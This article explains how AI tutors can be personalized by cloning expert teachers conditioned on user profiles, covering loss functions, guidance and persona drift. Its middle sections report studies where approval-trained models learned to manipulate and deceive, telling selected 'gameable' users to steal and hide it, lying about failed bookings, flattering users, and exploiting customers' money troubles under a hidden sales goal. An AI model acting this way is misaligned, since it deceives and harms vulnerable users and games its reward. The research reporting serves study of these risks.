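# Personalizing AI help by imitating experts with user profiles

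## Learning to help by copying experts

Imitation learning methods teach a machine a task from recordings of people who do it well. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual reason for using them, which is that an expert can often demonstrate a skill that she could not write down as a program. One of the earliest successes in the survey is ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon University project in which a small neural network learned to drive a vehicle by matching images to driving actions. Later systems learned to fly model helicopters and tie knots from human demonstrations.

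Helping people is also hard to capture in written rules. Tutors, therapists and carers help different people differently, often without being able to state the rule they follow. If recordings of their work exist, a model can learn to predict what the expert would have done, and then do that. If the recordings come with facts about each person, such as age, diagnosis, first language and goals, the model may also learn tailoring, which here means how an expert's help varies with the person receiving it.

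A program that tutors English could learn from thousands of lessons by experienced teachers. When a student writes, "Yesterday I have seen a good film," the program can hint at the mistake by pointing to the word "yesterday" and waiting, correct it by supplying "I saw", or leave it alone. Any of these may be right, depending on the student. A student who knows the rule can find the error from a hint, but a hint may only puzzle a beginner. A teacher may let the mistake go if a shy student has just started to talk.

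### The cloning objective

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. A demonstration is a recorded case of an expert helping someone: the situation and what the expert did. Behavior cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action in the recorded situations. *LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper about putting jobs in a good order, uses the plain objective, an average over all the demonstrations:

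$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $s_i$ is the situation in the $i$-th demonstration, $a_i$ is the expert's action in that situation, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The loss is high when the policy gives the expert's action a low probability. For example, if the teacher gave a hint, the loss for that demonstration is about 0.69 if the policy gave hinting a probability of 0.5, and about 2.30 if it gave hinting a probability of 0.1. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average loss.

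Suppose teachers saw the film sentence 100 times in otherwise identical situations, and hinted 60 times, corrected it 30 times and moved on 10 times. The policy with the lowest loss copies these frequencies, including the rare ones, so it hints with probability 0.6, corrects with 0.3 and moves on with 0.1.

For a language model, the action is a whole reply, which the model predicts piece by piece. Developers call this procedure supervised fine-tuning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes minimizing the same loss as equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{E} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which measures how far the clone's distribution $\pi_\theta$ lies from the expert's, $\pi^{E}$. This measure is asymmetric and heavily penalizes the clone for giving almost no probability to something the expert did, so the clone learns to spread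 its probability over everything in the demonstrations.

Neither form contains a term for whether the student learned anything. An imitation dataset may include a score for how well each case went, but behavior cloning doesn't use it.

### What a user profile holds

Osa and colleagues distinguish the state of a task, which changes during the task, from its context, which typically stays fixed. For a robot, the context might be the position of the object it has to grasp. For a tutor, it can be the user profile, which records features of the person being helped. A profile-conditioned policy receives both the state and the profile, while a general policy learns from the same demonstrations without the profile.

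Profile features differ in how long they hold, where they come from and whether they describe a need or an identity. The English tutor might have these:

| Feature | How long it holds | Where it comes from | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level: intermediate | Months | Inferred from a test or from writing | A need |
| Goal: a job interview in June | Until June | Stated | A need |
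| Dyslexia | Usually for life | Stated, or guessed from spelling | A need, and a sensitive fact |
| First language: Polish | For life | Stated, or guessed from errors | A need and an identity |
| Age: 63 | Changes predictably | Stated | Mostly an identity |
| Ethnicity | For life | Stated, or guessed from a name | An identity |

User features that change over time can become outdated. A tutor that relies on last year's reading level will give an improving student help she no longer needs. Inferred features can also be wrong, and people like them less than features they provide themselves. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked 530 people how acceptable they found various ways of personalizing an AI system. Methods that rely on what users deliberately state or rate averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that rely on inferences from demographics, chat history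 or psychological traits.

The distinction between need and identity matters most for deciding what a tutor may reasonably do with a feature, but it isn't always clear. A tutor can use reading level to choose which words to use. Ethnicity calls for no particular action, so a policy that responds to it is responding to something correlated with it in the data. First language falls in between. Polish has no articles, so a Polish speaker will probably struggle with "a" and "the", but her first language is also a good clue to where she comes from.

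### A kind of person and a single person

Commercial personalization usually means learning what one user likes from that user, rather than cloning. *PRISM-X* tested this approach with real people. In 2023, about 1,500 participants rated replies from language models. Kirk and colleagues used those ratings to train a model that learned a separate numerical code for each participant. Two years later, 530 of the participants returned to compare it with other models, without knowing which was which. They picked its first reply in 31.8% of trials, against 28.5% for a model trained on everyone's ratings pooled together and 22.0% for a model with neither kind of training. After full conversations, the model with individual codes scored about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled model. Learning individual preferences therefore brought only a small improvement, at least in how much people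 liked the conversation.

A profile-conditioned clone learns from what teachers did with, for example, intermediate Polish speakers preparing for interviews, and applies that pattern to the next such student. It can do this in her first lesson, before a system that learns from her own ratings has any ratings to learn from (in *PRISM-X*, a newcomer gets a generic code). The drawback is that the clone treats her as a typical member of her group. It may also help her in ways she would not have chosen, since many students dislike being corrected and good teachers correct them anyway.

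### Why not train on results?

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, a model trained by imitation copies the expert's steps without learning why they were good, and can at best become as good as the expert. Outcome optimization instead trains a model to raise a measured result, so the model can in principle do better than the experts. A tutor that tried many approaches and kept what raised test scores might discover that teachers correct too much.

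It is hard to measure how much a tutor helps. Test scores arrive months later and depend on many things besides the tutor. Ratings are immediate and free, so developers are tempted to use them, but approval is a poor measure of help. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant instructed to put accuracy before agreement kept 81.9% accuracy when users pushed back on its answers. The same assistant kept 59.6% without those instructions, and a strongly sycophantic version, which told users what they wanted to hear, kept 8.7%. Users nevertheless found the accurate assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

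*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI suspected that several changes had acted together, with the user feedback likely amplifying the shift. It also saw cases where the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a general effect.

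If a model's reward depends on a person's approval, anything that increases that approval raises the reward, including manipulation. Flattering everyone is a mild form of manipulation. If some people are easier to manipulate than others, the model can get more reward by identifying them.

### The 2024 experiment on targeted manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In their therapy setting, the model first received a user profile with the user's name, age, gender, occupation, relationship status, problem and its history, thought patterns and character traits. The user then wrote about an urge, such as to drink, gamble or steal, and the model replied. A second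 language model played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the thumbs-up conversations and away from the thumbs-down ones, then repeated the cycle with the new model.

Some of the users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Their profiles hinted that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while the other profiles described people who make their own decisions. When all users were gameable, harmful replies became the norm within a few rounds. In one conversation, a trained model told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that taking medication from work to sell was a clever plan, and advised her on how to keep anyone from noticing. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned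 to encourage those users' harmful urges while continuing to give the others appropriate advice.

Williams and colleagues worried that a word like "gullible" made gameable users too easy to identify, so they ran versions without it, with half the users gameable. In one, the profiles differed only in favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible users. In another version, the opening messages were identical and the model had to work out from the conversation which users were gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. So a model can use a profile field to target vulnerable users as long as the field correlates with how people rate, even if its meaning has nothing to do with vulnerability.

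As a countermeasure, mixing safety examples into the training data changed little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another model to discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some cases, but in a ticket-booking setting, the model that had learned to lie about failed bookings began talking users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the model trained with 2% gameable users from the original.

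The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the gameable ones to reward harm. They also set the 2% figure, so it isn't an estimate of how common such people are. The experiment supports the claim that a model trained on approval can learn to identify users who reward harmful replies, if such users exist and something in the input marks them out. The paper notes in passing that the profile is so important here because it gives the model information about the person who will judge its reply. A model trained on the judgments of paid annotators usually lacks that information, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share.

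### What later work has added

Later studies involved real users and much stronger models, but none of those below repeated the central finding with real people. In *PRISM-X*, training on participants' ratings made models more sycophantic by half a point on a ten-point scale and more inclined to act like a friend by 0.63 points. These are averages over all users, so they don't show whether the effects were larger for some.

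Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that users might form distorted beliefs, or make judgments and take actions that did not reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare, fewer than one in a thousand for the most common type. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of regret after acting on the model's advice or adopting its judgments, but stayed high when users had come to believe something false. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is trained to score replies by human preference and by standards of honesty and harmlessness. Selecting replies by its scores neither increased nor reduced harmful replies by much,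 which suggests that a carefully built reward is less dangerous than raw approval but is not a real safeguard.

The closest later work on targeting, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), used instructions and no training. It gave 15 models the job of advising a company's customers, along with a hidden goal of selling the option that the model would not have recommended. The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as whether money was very tight or no issue. Fourteen models pushed the goal, and twelve used the customer's distress or money trouble as a lever. Across the nine open models, the goal raised the use of money as a lever by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of it than for those who were not. Two OpenAI models showed no significant targeting of this kind. GPT-6.1-sol hardly pushed the goal, and GPT-5.4-mini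 used money as a lever less with customers who were short of it. Many models can therefore already use personal facts against people and will do so when given a reason, but developers can evidently reduce this.

### What the clone avoids and what it copies

The same facts that would let a clone tailor its help would therefore let an outcome optimizer find whom to influence. Even *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) lists this among the risks of personalization. Suppose the English tutor's profile of a student records that the student is anxious about exams. Teachers in the demonstrations may give anxious students gentler hints, and a clone will learn to do the same. A tutor trained on end-of-lesson ratings may learn that anxious students, unlike confident ones, give five stars when it skips their mistakes and praises them, and it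 would then teach the anxious students least.

An assistant can also avoid this problem without imitating experts. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it what house they wanted. The assistant was scored on the house itself rather than on anyone's opinion, so it had nothing to gain by fooling the user. Real players found it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation, and almost as helpful as an expert human. But the method needs a good model of how people behave and a goal that a computer can score during training. In Minecraft the program could count the blocks still out of place, but nobody has a comparable measure for a student's English.

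Copying experts therefore remains attractive for tutoring, therapy and care, despite its ceiling. The cloning loss doesn't reward a student's approval, so the clone learns to seek approval only if the experts did. But it also learns the experts' biases and bad habits. If some teachers flatter students who pay by the lesson, or a therapist keeps clients dependent, the clone learns to do the same. Because the loss pushes the clone to cover everything in the demonstrations, even an uncommon habit will appear occasionally. If the profiles show which clients the therapist kept dependent, the clone can also learn to single out similar clients. Someone has to read the demonstrations and remove such cases.

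Using ratings to decide which cases to remove would defeat the purpose. In early trials, Williams and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned the model to imitate only the best-rated conversations. Each round was ordinary cloning. This produced similar results to the more complex method they later chose, but more slowly and less reliably.

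## How the profile enters the policy

ALVINN, the 1988 driving network, had trouble at forks in the road. Its developer, Dean Pomerleau, reported that it could output two very different directions at once and often swung between them. The driver chose which way to turn based on where she wanted to go, but the camera image showed only the road.

In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) recorded the driver's intention along with the driving. Near an intersection, the demonstrator pressed a button for left, right or straight on. The network learned to predict steering and acceleration from the image and the command. After training, a passenger or a navigation program could direct the car with the same commands.

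A user profile can enter a tutor's policy in the same way. The analogy is imperfect because a command to turn left determines what the driver will do, while a student's reading level only makes some replies more likely than others.

### The conditioned objective

The loss for a profile-conditioned policy differs from the plain cloning loss by one symbol:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, u_i)$$

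Here $u_i$ is the profile of the person in the $i$-th demonstration. Minimizing this loss maximizes the average log-probability of the expert's action, given the situation and the profile.

How much can the profile lower the loss? With enough demonstrations, the best general policy copies how often experts take each action in each situation. Its average loss is then the conditional entropy $H(A \mid S)$, which is the uncertainty about the action $A$ that remains for someone who knows the situation $S$. The best profile-conditioned policy copies the frequencies for each kind of person, so its loss is $H(A \mid S, U)$. The difference is the conditional mutual information between action and profile:

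$$I(A;U \mid S) = H(A \mid S) - H(A \mid S,U)$$

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) uses the same identity for robots that follow instructions. Applied to a tutor, the identity measures how much better someone watching the lesson could predict the teacher's next move if they also knew who the student was. The improvement is zero if teachers treat all students alike in the same situation.

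Suppose that in one situation teachers hint to 80% of advanced learners and 20% of beginners, and that they see equal numbers of both. The best general policy hints half the time to everyone. Its loss is 1 bit per decision, the uncertainty of a coin toss (a bit is the unit for logarithms to base 2, and equals 0.69 in natural logarithms). The conditioned policy hints with probability 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the student, and its loss is

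$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

The profile therefore provides about 0.28 bits of information per decision. With it, the geometric average of the probability that the policy gives to the teacher's actual choice rises from 0.50 to about 0.61. Although the difference in teaching is large, the gain is limited because even the conditioned policy can't predict which fifth of the advanced learners will get no hint.

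The gain measures how much teachers tailor their help, whether or not the tailoring benefits students. It is also an average over everyone, so a feature that matters greatly to a few people barely affects it. Suppose 1% of students have dyslexia, and teachers always give hints to them and never to anyone else. The gain from knowing about the dyslexia is then only 0.08 bits per decision, and a model could miss the pattern and still have a low average loss. Codevilla and colleagues keep common commands from dominating training by putting equal numbers of each command in every batch.

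### Ways of feeding in the profile

The simplest method gives the model the profile as extra numbers alongside the situation. This works for any feature, including continuous ones such as age, and the model can apply what it learns from one student to others. But the model may ignore these numbers. Codevilla and colleagues therefore also built a network with a separate branch for each command. The branches shared the layers that processed the image, and the command selected which branch to use.

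The networks learned from two hours of human driving in a simulated town. Each then attempted 50 routes in that town and 50 in a new one:

| What the network received | Routes completed in training town | Routes completed in new town |
|---|---|---|
| Command, with a branch for each | 88% | 64% |
| Command as an extra input | 78% | 52% |
| Direction of the destination as an extra input | 24% | 30% |
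| No command | 20% | 26% |

The branched network also did better on a one-fifth-scale truck in a residential area, where it missed no turns and the network with the command as an input missed 11.1%. The branches helped with obeying commands but not with avoiding driving errors. In the training town, the branched network went 2.34 km between collisions or lane departures, compared with 3.97 km for the other network.

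A profile can contain the right information in a form that the model fails to use. The network that was given the direction of its destination did poorly for this reason. The direction is a good clue to which way to turn, but the network didn't learn to convert it into a series of turns, and eventually left the road to head straight for the goal. An AI tutor may likewise learn more easily from the word "intermediate" than from a list of old test scores.

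A separate branch for each command suited driving, which had only four. A tutor with six language levels, twenty first languages and five age bands would need 600 branches, and each would learn only from students with one combination of the three.

Adapters are a smaller kind of branch for large models. Developers freeze the main model and train a small set of additional weights on one group's demonstrations. In a common version called LoRA, the adapter for group $u$ changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W + B_u A_u$, where $B_u$ and $A_u$ are thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have a short side of eight, the adapter has about 0.4% as many weights as $W$. A developer can therefore store hundreds of adapters, but each still learns only from its own group.

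A learned embedding instead turns the whole profile into a list of numbers whose meaning the model learns during training. Similar people can get similar numbers, so the model can apply what it learned from one person to another. The individual codes in *PRISM-X* were learned embeddings. The drawback is lost detail. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes compressing a backstory of about 200 tokens, or word pieces, into 384 numbers. Broad traits such as political orientation survived, while secondary ones such as particular economic pressures tended to disappear. An English tutor's embedding of a student might keep "intermediate Polish speaker" but lose the fact that the student has an interview in June.

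Developers can give a language model the profile as text at the start of the prompt. *TACT* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with the student's level for an English tutor. Text can express almost anything, including goals that nobody foresaw when designing the profile. The model has also learned something about what "dyslexia" means from pretraining. This is convenient but risky, because a model that has never trained on the demonstrations will tailor its help to descriptions of such people in its pretraining text, which may not match what experts do.

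Training also seems to improve conversation quality. In *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features* (2025), models fine-tuned to follow language-level instructions kept to the requested level about as well as a prompted model did, and held better conversations. The prompted model's conversations became much worse at the most advanced level.

### Training with the profile sometimes blanked out

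A tutor also has to help people whose profile is empty. One model can work with or without a profile if developers replace the profile with a "blank" marker in some training examples, chosen at random. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced this method for image generators. Its model learned to produce an image of a given class, such as a malamute, or of any class when the label was blank.

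When the profile is blank, the model's best prediction is the average of what experts do for everyone in that situation, which is the general policy. In the hinting example, the model would learn to hint with probability 0.8 for "advanced", 0.2 for "beginner" and 0.5 for a blank profile. The tutor can fall back on the general policy for students unlike anyone in the demonstrations.

Developers have to hide profiles at random. If the only blank profiles came from students who had refused to fill in the form, the model would learn how teachers treat people who refuse. Developers should also hide only the profile. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) trained robot policies with the entire observation, including the camera images, hidden in 10% of examples. A tutor trained that way would learn from the blank examples what teachers do on average across all situations,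 regardless of what the student has just written. Developers can also hide profile features separately, so that the model can handle a half-completed profile.

Blanking reduces performance only slightly. *STEVE-1* (2023) trained a model to pursue goals in Minecraft and hid the goal 10% of the time. A version that was always given the goal did slightly better on a few measures when neither version used the technique that blanking makes possible.

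### Guidance

That technique is guidance, which compares the conditioned policy with the general one and exaggerates the difference:

$$\pi_g(a \mid s,u) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\right)^{g}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $g = 0$ gives the general policy, and $g = 1$ gives the conditioned policy. Values of $g$ above 1 go beyond what the model learned about the group. Some papers use a weight equal to $g - 1$, so a weight of 0 in those papers means ordinary conditioning.

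Suppose the general policy hints 50% of the time, and the policy for advanced learners hints 60% of the time. With $g = 3$, hinting gets a weight of $0.5 \times (0.6/0.5)^3 = 0.864$, and not hinting gets $0.5 \times (0.4/0.5)^3 = 0.256$. Dividing 0.864 by the total of 1.12 gives a 77% chance of a hint. If the policy for beginners hints 40% of the time, guidance pushes it equally far in the other direction:

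| $g$ | Hints to advanced learners | Hints to beginners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |

If teachers really hint to 60% of advanced learners, a tutor with $g = 3$ no longer imitates them. Guidance makes sense when the clone responds too weakly to the profile. If teachers hint to 80% of one group and 20% of another, and the clone has learned only 60% and 40%, then $g = 3$ brings it close to the teachers. The developer can choose $g$ by comparing the tutor with demonstrations it was not trained on. But a single value may not suit every feature. The clone may respond too weakly to reading level and too strongly to age, and guidance would strengthen both responses.

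By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the formula equals $p(u \mid s,a)/p(u \mid s)$, which measures how strongly an action suggests that the student has profile $u$. A large $g$ therefore favors actions that set the group apart from other people, even if they are not the group's most common actions. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with three overlapping clusters of points. As guidance increases, each cluster moves away from the other two and most of it shrinks into a smaller region.

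Guidance can still be very useful when a model follows its goal too loosely. In Minecraft, *STEVE-1* collected two to three times as many items with $g = 4$ as the version without blanking, which could not use guidance. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models, where it strengthened the effect of the prompt. People preferred the guided version of one assistant 75% of the time.

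*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) applied guidance to facts about the user. It ran the same language model with and without a statement such as "I am a toddler" and amplified the difference at each word. This doubles the computation but needs no special training, since an ordinary language model can already answer without the statement. Fifteen people judged film descriptions written for fans of particular genres to be more personalized as guidance increased. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by at most 4.6% at $g = 4$.

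The participants rated how personalized the descriptions were, which isn't the same as how useful they were. At high guidance, the model generated a description for a comedy fan claiming that *Blade Runner 2049*, a somber science fiction film, had campy acting that provided comic relief. He and colleagues present this as successful adaptation, but someone looking for a comedy would probably call it misleading.

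### When the situation already reveals the profile

A policy may also learn to ignore its profile. The mutual information $I(A;U \mid S)$ can't be larger than $H(U \mid S)$, the uncertainty about the profile that remains once the situation is known. If each student's level is obvious from the exercise in front of her, the level in the profile adds almost nothing to the prediction, even if teachers tailor their help closely to it.

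The best evidence comes from robotics, where a written instruction takes the place of the profile. People who record robot demonstrations often repeat one task in one scene, so a robot that sees a cabinet can assume the task is to open it. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models without the instruction. On 24 tasks where the scene largely gave away the task, a model without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, close to the 47.8% for a model with them. On another set, where the same scene could call for several tasks, success was 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them.

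A model may learn to ignore an instruction that it hardly needs. *APT* (2026) proves that if the scene leaves at most $\epsilon$ of uncertainty about the instruction, the best policy without the instruction has a loss at most $\epsilon$ higher than the best policy with it. It then argues that training tends to settle on the policy without the instruction because it is simpler. This second claim is plausible but not proven, and *LA4VLA* (2026) supports it with a direct test. When the researchers paired an instruction with a mismatched image of the same scene, the robot's movements shifted towards what the image implied. Movements for opposite instructions ended closer together, and the score for their separation fell from 0.55 to 0.05.

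None of this matters while the profile and the situation agree. If beginners in the demonstrations always worked on easy exercises, the tutor can learn to judge a student's level from the exercise, and it will do well on similar lessons. But when a beginner opens an advanced exercise out of curiosity, a tutor that has learned this will treat her as advanced, even though her profile correctly lists her as a beginner. Conversely, if a student's profile lists her as a beginner but she writes fluently, her writing is the better guide, and the policy is right to follow it.

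Developers can test whether the policy uses the profile by changing the profile, keeping the lesson the same, and checking whether the replies change. Guidance won't fix a policy that fails this test, because if the conditioned and general policies are identical, their ratio is 1, and raising it to any power still gives 1.

Better demonstrations would help, such as recordings of teachers using the same exercise with students of different levels. Branches are another option, since they force a separate policy for each group. Lian and colleagues instead changed the training by adding a reward for actions from which the model could infer the instruction. This raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% in simulated scenes unlike the training data. For a tutor, the same reward would have to be small, since it favors treating groups visibly differently whether or not the teachers did.

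### When the profile fades during a conversation

A profile that shapes the first reply may have little effect on the twentieth. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025), in *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, tested this with four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model acted as a Spanish tutor, with a prompt that gave the student's level as A1, B1 or C1 on the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), a six-level scale from A1 for beginners to C2. The same model also played the student, with a separate chat history. The experiment produced 360 lessons of nine turns each.

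The prompts influenced the tutors. On one readability scale, text for B1 students averaged 4 to 9 points harder than text for beginners, and text for C1 students averaged 12 to 17 points harder. But as the lessons continued, the text generally became harder to read at all three levels, and the differences between the levels shrank.

The simulated student makes this hard to interpret. Its prompt described a student learning Spanish but gave no level, so a tutor for beginners could have been talking to someone who wrote fluently. A good teacher would use harder language with such a student. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan acknowledge that the student may have influenced the tutor, though they expect similar results with people.

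*Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025) removed this doubt by using real students. Six university learners of Japanese, mostly beginners, each had four spoken conversations of six turns with a 72-billion-parameter model and marked whatever they did not understand. When the prompt gave only a short description of their level, they could not follow 60.6% of the replies. A detailed prompt, with a sample dialogue and 100 expressions the student knew, reduced this to 41.7%. With both prompts, the model's language rose further above the students' level as the conversation went on.

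A third method reduced the figure to 16.7%, with no meaningful drift. For each likely next word, a small classifier estimated the level of the unfinished reply with that word added, and the system raised the probability of words that kept the reply at the right level. This resembles guidance, except that a separate classifier supplies the evidence about the level. Unlike the prompt, the classifier is applied again at every word. The experiment had only about 36 replies for each method, but the difference is large.

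The same pattern appears in longer conversations with other kinds of prompt. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) assigned fictional characters to seven models and continued the dialogues for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually returned to how they behaved without a character, and did so faster when users asked for help with tasks than when they asked the character about itself, which is discouraging for tutors. The dialogues all fitted well within the amount of text the models could process, so the instructions were still part of the input. Although a character gives the model a role and a user profile describes the user, both reach the model as a few lines at the start of a growing text.

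A common explanation is that those lines receive less of the model's attention as other text accumulates. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites this hypothesis along with earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, the influence of a learned embedding also weakened as the dialogue grew, and the replies became more generic.

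Some fading of the profile's influence is harmless. Each message from a student reveals more about her level, so even a perfect clone would rely less on the recorded level by the end of a lesson. Its replies would still suit her, whereas a drifting tutor's replies are generic. Facts that don't show in her writing, such as the interview in June, remain as useful at the end as at the beginning.

One remedy is to keep reminding the model. In *Retcon*, Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the language level of earlier turns and inserted it as an instruction before them, so the conversation itself became a set of examples. Without any other example conversations, this cut the squared error from 1.62 to 0.82, so a typical miss fell from about 1.3 CEFR levels to 0.9. They tested one older Gemini model on prewritten conversations and did not report whether the error grew from turn to turn.

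Another remedy is to check each reply before the student sees it. The tutor in *Towards Reducing Foreign Language Anxiety Using Level-Appropriate Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) scores its draft by the share of sentences at or below the student's level, with half credit for those one level above. If the score is too low, a second model suggests simplifications. Only the final version enters the chat history, so rejected drafts can't raise the level of later replies. This works for language level because a classifier can measure it, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether a reply suits an anxious student.

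None of these drift experiments used a clone of expert teachers. A clone trained on whole lessons might drift less, because it would train on examples of teachers still using simple words with beginners near the end of a lesson, and its loss would rise if it predicted harder words there. Training only on short extracts from the start of lessons would remove that advantage.

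## What experts respond to when they tailor help

A clone can learn to tailor its help only in ways that the experts already do. Before adding a feature to a user profile, a developer therefore needs to know whether experts act differently because of it, and whether the people they help do better as a result. For example, if teachers speak slowly to everyone over 60, including age in the profile will lower the clone's loss, even if most older students gain nothing from slow speech. And if no teacher ever used recordings, the clone won't learn to offer them to students with dyslexia who would learn more from them.

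Most of the evidence below comes from tutoring, where researchers have recorded tutors at work and tested what their students learned.

### When a feature should change the help

Educational psychologists speak of an aptitude-treatment interaction when the effect of some kind of help depends on who receives it. "Aptitude" here covers any characteristic of the person. Let $Y(h,u)$ be the average result of help $h$ for people whose feature has the value $u$. Knowing the feature can then improve the average result by at most

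$$V = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\max_h Y(h,u)\right] - \max_h \mathbb{E}_u\left[Y(h,u)\right]$$

The first term is the average result when everyone gets the help that works best for people like them. The second is the result of giving everyone the single kind of help that works best overall.

Suppose beginners gain 12 points on a test from studying worked examples and 8 from solving problems alone, while advanced students gain 9 from examples and 14 from problems. With equal numbers of each, giving everyone problems is the best single choice, with an average gain of 11. Giving examples to the beginners and problems to the advanced students raises the average to 13, so $V$ is 2 points.

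Now suppose younger students gain 15 points from hints and 10 from corrections, and older students gain 9 and 6. Age predicts both how much a student will learn and how much better hints are than corrections. But hints are better for both groups, so $V$ is zero. If a teacher switched to corrections for older students, each of them would gain 3 fewer points, and a clone of that teacher would make the same mistake.

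Prior knowledge is the best-known learner feature that reverses which kind of help works best. Novices learn more, and faster, by alternating worked examples with problems than by only solving problems. Students who already know the method can learn more from solving problems. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. The usual explanation is that novices waste effort searching for a method, while experienced students waste it reading steps they could do themselves.

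The case for tailoring help to learning styles is much weaker. There is little good evidence that "visual" learners learn more from pictures and "auditory" learners learn more from speech, as the theory claims. People do report such preferences, but that doesn't show that matching helps. To show that, a study would have to assign both kinds of learner at random to pictures or speech and find that each kind learned more from its own format. Yet if the teachers in the demonstrations believe in learning styles, a profile field for learning style will predict their choices very well.

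### What tutors adjust

In *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, Kurt VanLehn, a researcher on tutoring systems, reviewed studies of adults who tutored one student at a time in a subject they knew well. He reports that their help with multistep problems varies with the student's competence. At first the tutor does most of the steps and explains them. Once the student can do a little, the tutor hands over the work and supports it with hints, feedback and questions. The tutor withdraws this support as the student improves, often starting with the hints given before the student tried a step. This pattern fits the expertise reversal effect, so the experts' tailoring probably helps in this case.

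Tutors do less diagnosis than researchers once expected. In a 1987 study, Ralph Putnam watched six experienced teachers each tutor five simulated pupils and one real one in adding whole numbers. Each teacher followed what Putnam called a curriculum script, a loosely ordered set of skills with activities for teaching them. They typically moved to the next type of problem once the pupil had answered two or three correctly. Putnam had assumed that they would build a detailed picture of each pupil's misconceptions and then correct them. The study was narrow, with six teachers and one topic, but VanLehn cites later work in which tutors also took tasks in order from simple to difficult and mainly adjusted the speed.

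Such a script is easy to clone because the order of topics is much the same for everyone, and the pace depends on answers already in the recording.

Tutors also respond to the kind of mistake. In one set of sessions that VanLehn describes, tutors directly acknowledged only 24% of errors, since they usually prefer pauses and questions that let the student find the problem. Other researchers found that tutors openly corrected obvious slips, such as typing errors, but were more indirect when the student seemed to have misunderstood something. A student who writes "Yesterday I have seen a good film" after five correct sentences in the past tense has probably just slipped, so a tutor who followed this pattern would supply "I saw". With a student who makes the mistake every time, the tutor would point to "yesterday" and wait, even though both students might be listed as "intermediate" in their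 profiles.

Tutors might also respond to temperament. They often praise students to keep them motivated, but VanLehn considers the effect on learning unclear. He cites a meta-analysis of hundreds of feedback interventions in which praise slightly reduced performance. An anxious student may still need encouragement to keep coming to lessons, but a clone that learns to praise anxious students more has copied a habit that nobody has shown to improve learning.

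### Giving tutors a profile

Tutors might tailor their help more if they knew more about the student. Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl (2006), in *How to Make Instructional Explanations in Human Tutoring More Effective*, tested this by giving some tutors what amounts to a short user profile. Thirty advanced psychology students each tutored a first-year student, who asked them by typed chat to explain depression and phobias. Half the tutors could see a panel rating the student's knowledge of clinical psychology in general, the theory under discussion and two specialist concepts. Each rating was low, moderate or high, based on a test the student had just taken.

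Students in both groups learned the basic concepts equally well. The difference appeared when they had to explain new cases, such as how a woman's fear of flying had developed:

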